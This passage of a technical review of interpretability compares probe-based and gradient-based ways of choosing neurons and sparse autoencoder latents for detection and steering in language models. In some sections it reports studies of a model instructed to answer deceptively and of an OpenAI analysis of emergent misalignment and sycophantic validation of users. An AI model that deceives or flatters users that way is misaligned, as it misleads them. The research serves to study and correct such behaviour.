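| Recognising paraphrases | 52% | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| Detecting hallucinations | 52% | 78% | 75% | 83% |
| Classifying news topics | 59% | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Commonsense questions | 61% | 64% | 75% | 76% |

Gradients can therefore help to detect an answer as well as change it. But the vote learned from labels, whereas the model's own answer did not use them, so some of the improvement may come from the labels. A probe trained on the same neurons' activations would have shown whether the gradients contained extra information, but the main experiments did not include one.

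### Does a neuron carry one concept?

Researchers doubted that neurons were useful partly because many of them respond to unrelated inputs. In the Anthropic paper *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what neurons contribute to the output, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

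One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates on a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to write "John". Its automatically generated description, which is based on when it activates, does not mention the name. A probe for religion or computer security could make this neuron seem to have no clear role, even though its effect on the output is simple to describe.

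The Jacobian lens, the method for reading a neuron's contribution, also relies on gradients. It averages Jacobians (the tables of gradients described in the previous section) over many token positions to show which concepts a vector inside the model represents. Some positions contribute very noisy gradients. An improved version, which Anthropic reported in October 2026, groups similar activations and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. It also uses layer-wise relevance propagation in its backward pass, as RelP does.

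Shone and Dunlap's result applies to neurons in general, so it doesn't show that neurons with large gradients are especially easy to interpret. It also doesn't mean that each fact has its own neuron. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented related concepts.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire reached a similar conclusion in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by tracing how neurons interact in a Qwen model. Most neurons had either a single role or one that was far more important than the rest, but some had several important ones. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy.

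They also tested how few neurons the model needs. In each layer, this model sends a token to a few of many small MLP blocks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92% of the neurons in the chosen experts to zero raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 models with the same limit on the loss. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 38% to 22%, but the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

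The 286,000 neurons have to keep all of a model's predictions nearly unchanged, while the 200 for subject-verb agreement only have to maintain one preference between two verb forms in simple sentences. A gradient can produce a small circuit because it starts from one narrowly chosen output.

### No direct contest

None of these studies ranks one model's neurons both by a probe and by the gradient of an output, then tests both selections on the same task. Antverg and Belinkov compared probe-based rankings but did not include a gradient-based one, and Arora and colleagues compared gradient-based scores with one another.

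The nearest comparison is Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). They chose neurons using the passages that activated them most, automatic descriptions and Jacobian lens readings. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steered models about as well as trained methods did. This fits the idea that probes are better for detection, but Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activated them as well as by what they contributed to the output.

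The subject-verb experiment would be a good place to compare the two kinds of ranking directly, because both use a similar quantity there. The change in a neuron's activation, averaged over sentence pairs, is the difference between its average activations for singular and plural subjects. Gurnee and colleagues used the same kind of difference for their first selection of neurons. If the gradient is about the same for every sentence, RelP ranks neurons by this difference, weighted by each neuron's effect on the verb. Testing circuits chosen by the difference alone, by a sparse probe and by RelP would show how much the gradient adds.

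## Sparse autoencoder features: those that detect a concept and those that change the output

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of learned features, called latents. It is trained without concept labels or a target output, so researchers have to choose among thousands of latents afterward. They usually look for latents that are active on texts containing the concept. They can instead choose latents by their effect on the output, using a gradient or a direct test. The two methods mostly yield different latents.

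### One vector for reading and one for writing

A sparse autoencoder processes an activation h in two steps:

fᵢ = σ(eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

To calculate fᵢ, the activation of latent i, the encoder adds a constant bᵢ to the dot product of h and the latent's encoder vector eᵢ, then applies the function σ, which sets low values to zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's activation by its decoder direction dᵢ, then sums the results and a constant vector c to get ĥ. Training brings ĥ close to h while keeping most latents at zero for any one token. Most of the studies below use Google's Gemma Scope autoencoders, many of which have 16,384 latents for a single layer.

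The encoder vector works like a probe and the decoder direction like a steering vector, since raising fᵢ by 1 adds dᵢ to the activation. If g is the gradient of an output y with respect to h, the output's sensitivity to the latent is

∂y/∂fᵢ = g · dᵢ

The encoder vector does not appear in this formula. It determines when the latent is active, while the decoder direction and the later layers determine how changing the latent affects the output. The two vectors are trained together to reconstruct the activation, but this training doesn't require the latent to promote the concept it detects.

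### Input scores and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured both roles in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. For each latent, they start from the 20 tokens whose logits its decoder direction would raise most if it went straight to the output. They find these tokens by normalising the direction and taking its dot product with the unembedding vector of every token in the vocabulary, a method called the *logit lens*.

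The *input score* is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are on its list. A high score means the latent responds to the tokens its decoder direction points to.

For the *output score*, Arad and colleagues run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience,", once normally and once with the latent strongly amplified. For each run they calculate

P = p × (1 − r/V)

where p is the probability of the highest-ranked token from the list, r is its rank among all tokens, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the amplification minus P without it. Gemma's vocabulary is so large that the bracket is close to 1 for any token near the top, so the score is practically the probability that the listed token gained.

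One latent in layer 8 has a list of different spellings of "primary". Its input score is 0.82 because it mostly activates on that word, but its output score is only 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues amplified it after the words "She saw a", the model wrote a sentence about a teacher at medium strength and repeated the word "school" over and over at high strength. They explain that the model wrote as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 with "hair" on its list had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, the model wrote about a girl with "her hair a mess".

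The "primary" latent makes "school" more likely, but the output score doesn't capture this effect because it only covers the tokens on the latent's own list. A gradient of the logit for "school" could have revealed it. A latent with a low output score doesn't promote the words on its list, but it may still strongly influence other words.

Arad and colleagues calculated input and output scores for 100 random latents from every layer of two Gemma 2 models, 2,600 latents in the smaller model and 4,200 in the larger. In a scatter plot of the two scores, most latents lie near one of the axes, so few score high on both. Latents in the first half of the layers tend to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reverses in the last third, and both scores are low in the layers between. Gemma uses the same vectors to read tokens in and to score them at the end, which may be why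 an early latent for "primary" has that word on its list at all.

The few latents that score high on both detecting a concept and changing the output often behave like the "primary" latent. For example, a latent with "contact" at the top of its list made the model write "lenses", and one for "mission" made it write "statement".

### Does the output score predict steering?

To test this, Arad and colleagues had the steered models continue 50 neutral openings by up to 20 tokens and counted how many words from the latent's list appeared. The average was about 0.5 to 0.6 words per text across all latents, and 1.1 to 1.4 among latents with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of latents at random made no real difference. In the later layers alone, filtering by output score still raised the average from about 0.8 to the same range, so depth doesn't explain the whole gain.

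This test is partly circular, because the output score and the count both depend on the same list of tokens. The *AxBench* benchmark is more independent because another language model judges the steered text. These are the scores for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B:

| Latents or method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All latents, in the original benchmark | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All latents, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
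| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Mean difference, in the original benchmark | 0.322 | 0.158 |

The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues report for their filtered latents is relative to the original benchmark's result. Compared with their own rerun, the improvement is 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31. They suggest the rerun may have scored higher because of different instructions or an unstable judge.

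Another problem is that the methods are compared on different sets of concepts. *AxBench* pairs each concept with one latent, so filtering out a latent also removes its concept. The filtered average covers only the remaining concepts, while the mean-difference score covers all 500. The result is good evidence that the output score helps predict which latents will steer well, but it doesn't show that a sparse autoencoder can steer an arbitrary concept better than a mean difference can.

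### Adding a gradient to the activation

The output score needs a separate run for every latent. *Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses gradient times activation, which scores all latents with one backward pass per prompt. The paper compares this with ranking latents by their average activation on the same prompts, so the two rankings differ only in whether they use the gradient.

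Shu and colleagues tested the chat version of Gemma 2 9B on questions about text passages from the SQuAD dataset, using only questions it had already answered correctly. They removed the top latents at layer 9 and measured how many answers were still exactly right. In a second test, they copied in the values of the top latents from another question about the same passage, to see whether the model would answer that question instead.

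| Ranking | Still correct without the top latent | Without the top 10 | Without the top half | Switched to the other answer, top 10 copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 95% | 92% | 53% | 4.6% |
| Gradient × activation | 80% | 51% | 31% | 8.0% |

Removing ten latents chosen with the gradient did about as much damage as removing half of the active latents chosen by activation alone. The invented neurons in the previous section illustrate the same distinction, since a neuron could have a high activation but no effect on the answer.

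Copying latents was much less successful than removing them. Even with the gradient, only 8% of answers switched, and copying more than ten latents made the result worse. It's easier to find latents that a correct answer depends on than latents that are enough to produce a different one. The activation ranking used no labels, so this experiment didn't test latents that detect a particular concept.

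### Four labelled concepts

*From Isolation to Entanglement* used labels to choose latents in Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. The researchers generated sentences with four known properties: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For each value of each property, such as "past tense", they chose the latent whose activation correlated most with the label.

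Most latents were informative about only one concept, which suggested that steering them would be equally specific. To find out, the researchers set the chosen latent to five times its highest activation in the training data and measured how the log-odds of all the concepts changed. They define selectivity as

selectivity = change in the target concept / sum of the changes in unrelated concepts

with every change counted as positive. On Gemma 2 2B, when the concepts were nearly uncorrelated in the training data, the average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.45 for three types of autoencoder. Each sum covers seven to nine unrelated values, so a selectivity of 0.25 means that the typical side effect was about half as large as the intended effect. Detecting one concept therefore didn't mean changing only that concept.

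Steering each latent by itself changed several concepts. When the researchers steered two latents together, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, so interactions between latents don't explain these side effects.

They then chose latents by gradient times activation instead. Steering these latents generally changed the target concept much more, but slightly less selectively. This makes sense because the method selects for a large effect and doesn't penalise effects on other concepts.

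However, the measured outcome was the logit of a probe on the model's final layer, not the text the model generated. The gradient was also computed from such a probe, so the method chose latents for practically the same quantity that the experiment measured. The researchers argue that the final layer is a better guide to the output than earlier layers, and they show a few steered texts as a check. But raising the probe logit there may barely change the text, just as editing the last layers of Othello-GPT did not change its moves.

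### Splitting a truth probe into latents

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, gave the chat version of Gemma 2 9B true and false statements, told it to answer deceptively, and measured its answer directly by comparing its logits for "True" and "False". They also used a linear probe for truth at layer 20, with weights w.

They ranked the latents in two ways:

probe score = |w · dᵢ|

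gradient score = average of |g · dᵢ|

The vector g is the gradient of a logit difference, the logit for "True" minus the logit for "False". Both scores use the same decoder directions, so the rankings differ only because w and g differ. The two rankings shared 12 of their top 100 latents, compared with fewer than one expected by chance, but the rank correlation over all latents was only 0.10.

Tiwari and colleagues then removed sets of latents and counted how often the answer flipped. For sets of 16, the results were:

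| How the latents were chosen | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| At random | 1.0% |
| High probe score, but not among the top gradient scores | 6.1% |
| High probe score and high gradient score | 13.0% |
| Large contribution to the probe's actual output | 17.6% |

Removing larger sets of shared latents flipped up to 27% of answers. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips don't come from broken output. Removing the latents chosen for their probe score alone moved the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the shared latents did, but changed fewer answers.

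The method in the last row of the table flipped more answers than the shared set did without using the gradient of the answer, which complicates the conclusion that a gradient is needed. It chose latents by their share of the probe's score on real inputs, which depends on how active each latent is as well as on w · dᵢ. Much of the weakness of the plain probe ranking therefore seems to come from choosing latents that are rarely active, since removing an inactive latent changes nothing.

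The gap also shrank when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the latents on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. The shared latents flipped 12.2% of answers, and the probe-only latents flipped 8.5%. The main comparison did not include a set chosen by gradient alone, so it does not measure how much the probe score adds to the gradient.

### OpenAI's search for latents behind misaligned answers

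The outputs discussed so far were short answers or probe scores. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, looked for the latents behind whole responses in OpenAI models. A typical autoencoder in this work has about two million latents, too many to test individually. Earlier work at OpenAI had therefore compared a model before and after a harmful fine-tuning, picked the latents whose activation had changed most, and tested those by steering. But a latent's activation can change a lot without causing the behaviour, so selecting latents this way could miss the important ones.

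The new method scores a latent by its attribution to a completion C:

δᵢ = −(g · dᵢ) × ((a − ā) · dᵢ)

In this formula, a is the activation at one token of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss on C, which is the negative log of the completion's probability. The minus sign makes δᵢ positive for latents that made the completion more likely. For example, if g · dᵢ is −0.2, and the activation's component along dᵢ is 3 compared with an average of 1, then δᵢ is 0.4. Moving the component back to its average would raise the loss by about 0.4, making the completion about two-thirds as likely. The formula uses the component along the decoder direction in place of the latent's activation, and leaves out the encoder.

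Dupre la Tour and Mossing calculate this score for two completions of the same prompt, one with the unwanted behaviour (C) and one without it (C′), and subtract. The activations on the prompt are identical in both cases, because the model has not yet written anything. Only the gradients differ, so the difference is

Δδᵢ = ((∇ log p(C) − ∇ log p(C′)) · dᵢ) × ((a − ā) · dᵢ)

The first factor measures how sensitive the choice between the two completions is, just as the gradient of a logit difference does for the choice between two words. The second measures how unusually active the direction is. The result is averaged over the prompt's tokens and over all pairs of completions.

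The researchers tested this on two behaviours. The first was emergent misalignment, in which a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information became misaligned in other ways too. They sampled 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned completions from this model. The second was endorsing a simulated user's beliefs when the model shouldn't, and they sampled 148 pairs from a different model that sometimes did this. For each behaviour, they selected the 100 latents with the largest difference in attribution and the 100 whose activation differed most between the misaligned model and a separate aligned model. They steered with each latent on either list and had another language model grade the responses.

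For both behaviours, more latents from the attribution list could steer the model towards or away from the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. Attribution ranked the same latent first for both behaviours. That latent also had the strongest effect when used to steer an aligned model, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" latent. The texts that activate it most are long political arguments, and the words its decoder direction promotes include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". Steering with it makes the model aggressive and inflammatory. From the activating texts alone, it would have looked like a latent for political commentary, with no obvious connection to bad health advice.

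These results support choosing latents by attribution, but the two lists differ in what was compared as well as in the measure used. The attribution list comes from comparing two completions of one model, while the activation list comes from comparing two models. The fine-tuned model may differ from the aligned one in many ways unrelated to misaligned answers, and any of those differences can put latents on the activation list. The difference in activation between two completions would have been a closer match for the attribution difference. It would have to be measured on the completion tokens, since it is zero on the prompt.

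Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend using the gradient alone to find latents for steering, and attribution to find latents that helped produce a given completion. They advise computing attribution on responses the model generated, since other text may be unrelated to what causes the model's behavior.

### What an activation can reveal about an intervention

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show that the gap between the two kinds of score is general. In one of their examples, two coordinates always have the same value x, and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, with a slope of 1, but changing that coordinate has no effect on the output. The data cannot show this because the coordinates never vary separately.

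Observed activations and outputs show how a network responds only along directions in which the activations vary. If an intervention moves the activation even partly outside those directions, networks that behave identically on all the observed inputs can respond with an effect of any size, positive or negative. This limitation has been proved for every score calculated from activations and outputs alone, including correlations, mean differences and probe weights. A gradient avoids the problem because it uses the network itself.

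Guo and colleagues then split the gap between a linear probe's prediction and the attribution into three parts:

- The output may curve, so its slope across many inputs differs from its average slope at each input.
- Other parts of the activation may vary together with the latent, while the intervention changes only the latent. This explains the example with two equal coordinates.
- In an ablation, the size of the change may depend on the input, and the model may be more sensitive on inputs where the change is large.

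Averaging a latent's change and its gradient separately before multiplying them can underestimate the latent's effect. Suppose a latent has an activation of 2 and a gradient of 1 on half of the inputs, and both are 0 on the rest. Ablating it lowers the output by 2 on half of the inputs, or by 1 on average. Multiplying the average change in the latent, −1, by the average gradient, 0.5, gives only −0.5. Sparse latents are especially prone to this error because they are inactive on most inputs.

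Guo and colleagues measured the gap in GPT-2, Llama 3.1 8B and two Gemma 2 models. The tasks included naming capitals, giving antonyms and doing simple arithmetic, and the output was the log-probability of the answer. When they steered by a small amount, the attribution matched the measured effect almost exactly, while the slope of a probe typically overestimated it by a factor of more than 100.

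The gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect of ablating a single latent in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe. The probe did worse than guessing because it read only the final token. Many latents were active only at earlier tokens, so the probe predicted no change, which counted as an error. Probes that averaged over all tokens largely fixed this problem, but their predictions still had the opposite sign to the attribution in 16% to 54% of cases, depending on the model and the type of average.

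The most useful test for choosing latents used new prompts. Across 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues used each method to select up to ten latents per task, ablated them together, and measured the change in the answer's log-probability in standard deviations.

| Attribution compared with | Average lead of attribution | Combinations where attribution had the larger effect |
|---|---|---|
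| Probe coefficient | 1.06 | 28 |
| Correlation | 0.95 | 28 |
| Rank test | 0.93 | 28 |
| Mean difference | 0.72 | 24 |
| FDFI | 0.49 | 23 |

FDFI is a statistical measure of importance that allows for dependence between latents. Attribution's advantage over it is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the difference, from −0.18 to 1.44, includes zero. Among the simpler methods, the mean difference came closest to attribution, and on Gemma 2 2B it did as well. That fits the results for truthfulness and sentiment, where the mean difference was a better guide to steering than a probe's weights.

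This comparison supports the earlier studies, and it fixes the main weakness of OpenAI's study by applying every method to the same model and prompts. But its probes predicted the model's own answer rather than a concept label, so it tests whether latents that track the output also drive it. The score is the absolute size of the effect, so a set of latents that made the answers worse would score as high as a set that improved them by the same amount.

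The gradient's advantage depends on the size of the steering step. In another comparison, also with 28 combinations, Guo and colleagues checked whether each method ranked first the latent with the strongest response to steering. Attribution did so in all 28 with steps of one standard deviation, in 16 with steps as large as the latent's highest observed activation, and in 5 with steps five times that large. Random choice would be right in about 3. *From Isolation to Entanglement* steered at five times the highest activation, so its result that gradient-chosen latents have larger effects could easily depend on that choice of strength.

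### Rules that do better than the output score

The output score uses a large step, so it doesn't rely on a gradient staying accurate. Its weakness is the fixed list of tokens. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, drop the list. They amplify a latent and measure the change in

C = −(1/k) × (sum of log p over the k most likely tokens)

which reflects how evenly the model spreads its probability over its leading candidates. They prefer latents that change C the most, in either direction. The "primary" latent could do well by this rule, because it would change C if it made the model confident of "school".

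Wang and colleagues trained 90 autoencoders on three models and scored their latents by the *AxBench* method:

| Choice of latents | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in C | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.5% over the output score, although the averages in the table imply improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%. The new rule may also have had an unfair advantage. They divided the latents into tiers by change in C, tested subsets for steering, and kept the best for each autoencoder, so the selection relied partly on steering results.

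They also tested whether interpretable latents steer better. They measured interpretability by how well a language model could predict from a latent's description whether it would be active, which tests only what activates the latent. Autoencoders with more interpretable latents steered slightly better on average (rank correlation 0.30). But interpretability didn't predict how much an autoencoder's steering improved from selecting its best latents (−0.07).

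In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to write separate descriptions of what activates a latent and what it promotes. Both descriptions passed their tests for 215 latents in Gemma 2 2B, and the two differed in meaning for 70.7% of these. Most of the differing meanings were still related. For example, one latent activates on the subject of tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. About 7% of the latents had no clear connection between the two meanings, such as one that activates on "progress" and promotes British forms like "whilst". What activates a latent is therefore often a fair guide to the general subject of the output, but it does not reliably predict the words that steering will produce.

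A language model then used both descriptions to judge which latents would steer well on 500 *AxBench* concepts. Liu and colleagues averaged the steering score over every cut-off, from keeping a few latents to keeping them all. On this average, the model's selection beat the output score by 30.5% and no selection by 23.2%, so the output score did about 6% worse than no selection. The output score clearly helped in the other two studies, but they used different layers and cut-offs. How much it helps seems to depend on the setting more than the first results suggested.

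Some methods select latents using both their activation and their effect on the output. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) first keeps the 300 latents that are active more often on task prompts than on neutral ones, then discards those that hardly change the model's next-word probabilities. Even after this filter, some latents produced no response at any steering strength tested. In a 9-billion-parameter model, their share was 2.7% at layer 20 and 46% at layer 36. Arad and colleagues found higher output scores in later layers, so latents there may promote clearer sets of words but need much stronger steering.

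All these rules score latents one at a time, which is a problem when several latents share a concept. *From Isolation to Entanglement* found that a probe generally needed about ten latents to recover most of the available information about one of the paper's concepts. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) therefore starts with the highest-scoring latents and adds similar latents with low scores. A latent that contributes only a small part of a concept would fail most tests of its individual effect, even if the group steers the model well.

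## Toxicity and truthfulness: tracing a probe's score and the next word on the same prompts

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the latents of one layer twice, once by a truth probe and once by the gradient of the model's answer. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) make a similar comparison across a model's layers. On each prompt, they trace a probe's score and the next token's logit back to the features that produced them.

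Palit and colleagues' motivating example is a prompt that quotes abuse in a neutral setting. It begins "The harassment report included:", gives a toxic quotation and continues "The platform". A model may well predict "removed" as the next word. Tracing the logit of "removed" explains this prediction, but not how the model recognised the quotation as toxic. To study that, they trace the score of a toxicity probe instead.

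### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A *transcoder* resembles a sparse autoencoder but, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, it imitates an MLP block instead of rebuilding an activation. It takes the block's input x and predicts the block's output:

MLP(x) ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

As in an autoencoder, fᵢ is the activation of feature i and dᵢ is its decoder direction. An autoencoder's features usually combine many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, which makes it hard to trace one feature's effect on another. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders in 2024 for this reason. When a transcoder replaces each MLP block, only attention and normalisation lie between one feature and a later one. Both become linear if we hold the attention weights and the normalising divisors fixed, as in Transluce's neuron circuits.

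Palit and colleagues use *cross-layer transcoders*, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) found that this shortens the chains between prompt and output, because a signal that persists through several layers needs only one feature.

An *attribution graph* shows how the active features produced a target on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors left over by the transcoder, and the target. The edge from a feature to a later node is

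edge = f × (d · g)

where g is the gradient of the later node's input with the attention weights and divisors fixed. This is gradient times activation, with the later node as the target. A cross-layer feature writes in several places, so its edge adds up d · g over all of them. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes, one backward pass gives all the edges into a node, and repeating this for every node gives the whole graph.

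Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" led to features that promote the right letter in the right place, which led to a feature for saying "DAG". The word "National" had little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, an effect the graph leaves out because it holds attention weights fixed.

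Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers prune the graph. Palit and colleagues used the open-source library that Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues introduced for this work in *Circuit-Tracer*, and kept the features that together explain 80% of the effect on the target. The pruned graph is still a hypothesis about the model, because the transcoder may compute the same output differently than the model does. Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by ablating features and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect.

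### Changing the target

A probe's score is a dot product, like a token's logit, but it uses the probe direction and an earlier residual stream:

toxicity score = h₂₂ · u

where h₂₂ is the last token's activation at layer 22 and u is the probe direction. Palit and colleagues therefore only have to start the backward pass from u at layer 22 instead of from a token's vector at the end. They call this *concept-targeted attribution*. The software now supports such targets directly: in February 2026, Decode Research released a version of circuit-tracer that can trace back from any vector of the right length.

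The direction u is the mean difference, scaled to length 1. Palit and colleagues chose it because earlier work had found that it affects outputs more than the weights of a logistic regression do. But the accuracies they report, such as 90.0% for toxicity and 88.2% for truthfulness, are for a version corrected for the covariance within each class, which is close to a Fisher discriminant. Sadeghi and Becker found that a mean difference can be much worse than a corrected direction at detecting a concept, so these accuracies may overstate how well the traced score detects the concept.

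For each concept, they chose the layer where the average score of positive examples rises most sharply, reasoning that the model builds the concept there rather than just carrying it forward. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers numbered from 0, they chose layer 22 for toxicity, 21 for sentiment, 15 for reasoning and 14 for truthfulness.

### Removing features from one graph or both

On each prompt, Palit and colleagues compared the two pruned graphs and removed three sets of features in turn: those only in the probe's graph, those only in the logit's graph, and those in both. After each removal, they measured the probe's score and checked whether the most likely next token had changed. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B:

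| Concept (score before removal) | Features removed | Approximate number | Score after removal | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (102.52) | Probe graph only | 190 | 41.28 | 0% |
| | Logit graph only | 347 | 101.82 | 100% |
| | Both graphs | 166 | 36.50 | 38% |
| Sentiment (28.31) | Probe graph only | 203 | −12.11 | 0% |
| | Logit graph only | 394 | 28.70 | 100% |
| | Both graphs | 174 | 0.57 | 30% |
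| Truthfulness (41.87) | Probe graph only | 168 | 29.84 | 25% |
| | Logit graph only | 297 | 41.84 | 100% |
| | Both graphs | 190 | 2.93 | 67% |
| Reasoning (−21.44) | Probe graph only | 130 | −16.39 | 0% |
| | Logit graph only | 539 | −20.91 | 92% |
| | Both graphs | 195 | −11.24 | 17% |

For toxicity, removing the probe-only features cut the probe's score by 60% but changed no next tokens. Removing the logit-only features changed every next token but lowered the score by only 0.70. Palit and colleagues conclude that "knowing and saying" depend on separate mechanisms.

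The separation is weaker for truthfulness. Removing the probe-only features lowered the score by 29% and changed a quarter of the tokens, while removing the shared features lowered it by 93% and changed two thirds. Palit and colleagues suggest that checking facts relies on some of the same features as producing text. The truthfulness probe also sits eight layers earlier than the toxicity probe, so more later layers can depend on the features it uses. Depth can't fully explain this, though, because the reasoning probe is only one layer later and removing its shared features changed far fewer tokens.

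The reasoning probe was unusual because its score was negative on every test prompt, so removing features raised it towards zero. Palit and colleagues interpret the negative score as the absence of a reasoning signal at the final token. The sign alone doesn't establish that, because the probe's threshold is the midpoint between the two classes' average scores, and that midpoint need not be zero. For the same reason, the fall in the toxicity score to 41.28 doesn't show whether the probe's classification changed.

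In Llama 3.2 1B, removing probe-only features never changed the next token, and removing logit-only features always did. The effects on the probe scores were less consistent. Removing the shared features raised the toxicity score from 0.43 to 0.67 instead of lowering it, and removing the probe-only features moved the sentiment score from −0.47 past zero to 2.40. The truthfulness probe, at layer 1, was only 55.2% accurate and had about 11 probe-only features. Removing them changed its score by 0.001, less than the 0.020 change from removing the logit-only features, so this is no evidence of a separate mechanism for truthfulness.

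The number of prompts behind each percentage is unclear. Palit and colleagues say they used 50 per concept, but rates of 25%, 67% and 17% are impossible with exactly 50 prompts.

### Are the mechanisms separate?

Part of the result follows from the order of the layers. A probe at layer 22 can't depend on anything in layers 23 to 25, but the next token can. Ameisen and colleagues found that features that promote particular tokens are common in late layers, so many of the logit-only features may lie after the probe. Removing these can't change the probe's score, whatever the model does with the concept. This matters more for the truthfulness probe, which has 11 layers after it. Even a feature from an early layer can act after the probe, because cross-layer features also write to later layers. Palit and colleagues don't report which layers the logit-only features are in, so readers can't tell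 how much of the near-zero effect was guaranteed.

A single mechanism could produce the same result. Suppose a feature for slurs raises the toxicity score at layer 22, and a feature at layer 23 that depends on that score promotes "removed". Removing the later feature would change the next token but not the toxicity score, even though the model produced "removed" because the quotation was toxic. Removing only features that act before the point where the probe measures toxicity would rule out this explanation.

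The probe-only features are better evidence, because most of the model's output could in principle depend on them. Removing them lowered the toxicity score by 61 and changed no tokens, while removing the shared features lowered it by 66 and changed 38% of tokens. For sentiment, removing the probe-only features had the larger effect on the score and still changed no tokens. So a fall in the score is not enough to change the next token on these prompts, and the shared features must also affect that token in other ways.

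But the probe's score is more sensitive than the most likely next token. The score is continuous, so it reflects any change, while the most likely token stays the same until another overtakes it. A removal could halve the probability of "removed" and still count as having no effect. Comparing the full next-token probabilities would have been a fairer test.

In Gemma, the logit-only sets were also 1.8 to 4.2 times as large as the probe-only sets. But size alone doesn't explain the difference in tokens. For toxicity in Llama, the logit-only set was smaller (203 features against 244), and removing it still changed the next token on every prompt. Palit and colleagues don't report removing random features, a test that would show how often the next token changes when any several hundred active features are removed. The probe-only sets provide some of this evidence, since removing about 190 features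 from Gemma left its next token unchanged on toxic prompts.

The way the sets were chosen also makes a clean separation more likely. Probe-only features have a large estimated effect on the score but too small an effect on the logit to be kept after pruning. If the estimates are accurate, removing these features will affect the score more than the token for almost any pair of targets. Tracing a random direction at layer 22 in the same way would show how much of the separation is specific to toxicity.

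In Gemma, the features shared by the two graphs make up 46% to 60% of the probe's graph, depending on the concept. For toxicity, the shared features were fewer than the probe-only features but lowered the score slightly more. These results are hard to reconcile with the conclusion that the two circuits do not overlap.

A more basic problem is that the next token may have little to do with the concept being probed. The word after "The platform" may not depend much on whether the quotation is toxic. The truthfulness data consist of complete statements such as "The capital of Japan is Osaka.", so the next token usually begins another sentence. A model could use truth or toxicity when asked about it but ignore it on these prompts. Tiwari and colleagues' target, the choice between "True" and "False", was a better test of whether a truth probe's features affect the model's judgement.

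The experiment shows that features which strongly affect a probe's score can leave the next token unchanged, but not that the model has separate mechanisms for representing a concept and expressing it.

### What makes the probes respond

Tracing a probe's score also helps check what the probe detects. Palit and colleagues trained the toxicity probe on toxic sentences paired with polite versions of the same content, and argue that this isolates harmful intent from keywords. But the two features that best predicted the probe's score were in layer 0. One responds to insults about people's intelligence and the other to expletives and slurs. Polite rewriting removes these words, so the probe may largely be detecting them. Such a probe would give the quotation in the harassment report a high score whether or not the writer endorsed it.

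There are similar reasons to doubt the other probes. The most informative feature for sentiment was active on 87 of 100 prompts and about equally strong on positive and negative reviews, so it seems to detect that the text is a review. An informative feature for truthfulness responds to the names of cities and countries. The reasoning probe's positive examples were questions that require several steps, and its negative examples were questions about a single fact. A feature for comparisons such as "formal or casual" appeared in the graphs of 71 reasoning prompts and in none of the others. This feature may help the probe recognise a type of question rather than the reasoning needed to answer it.

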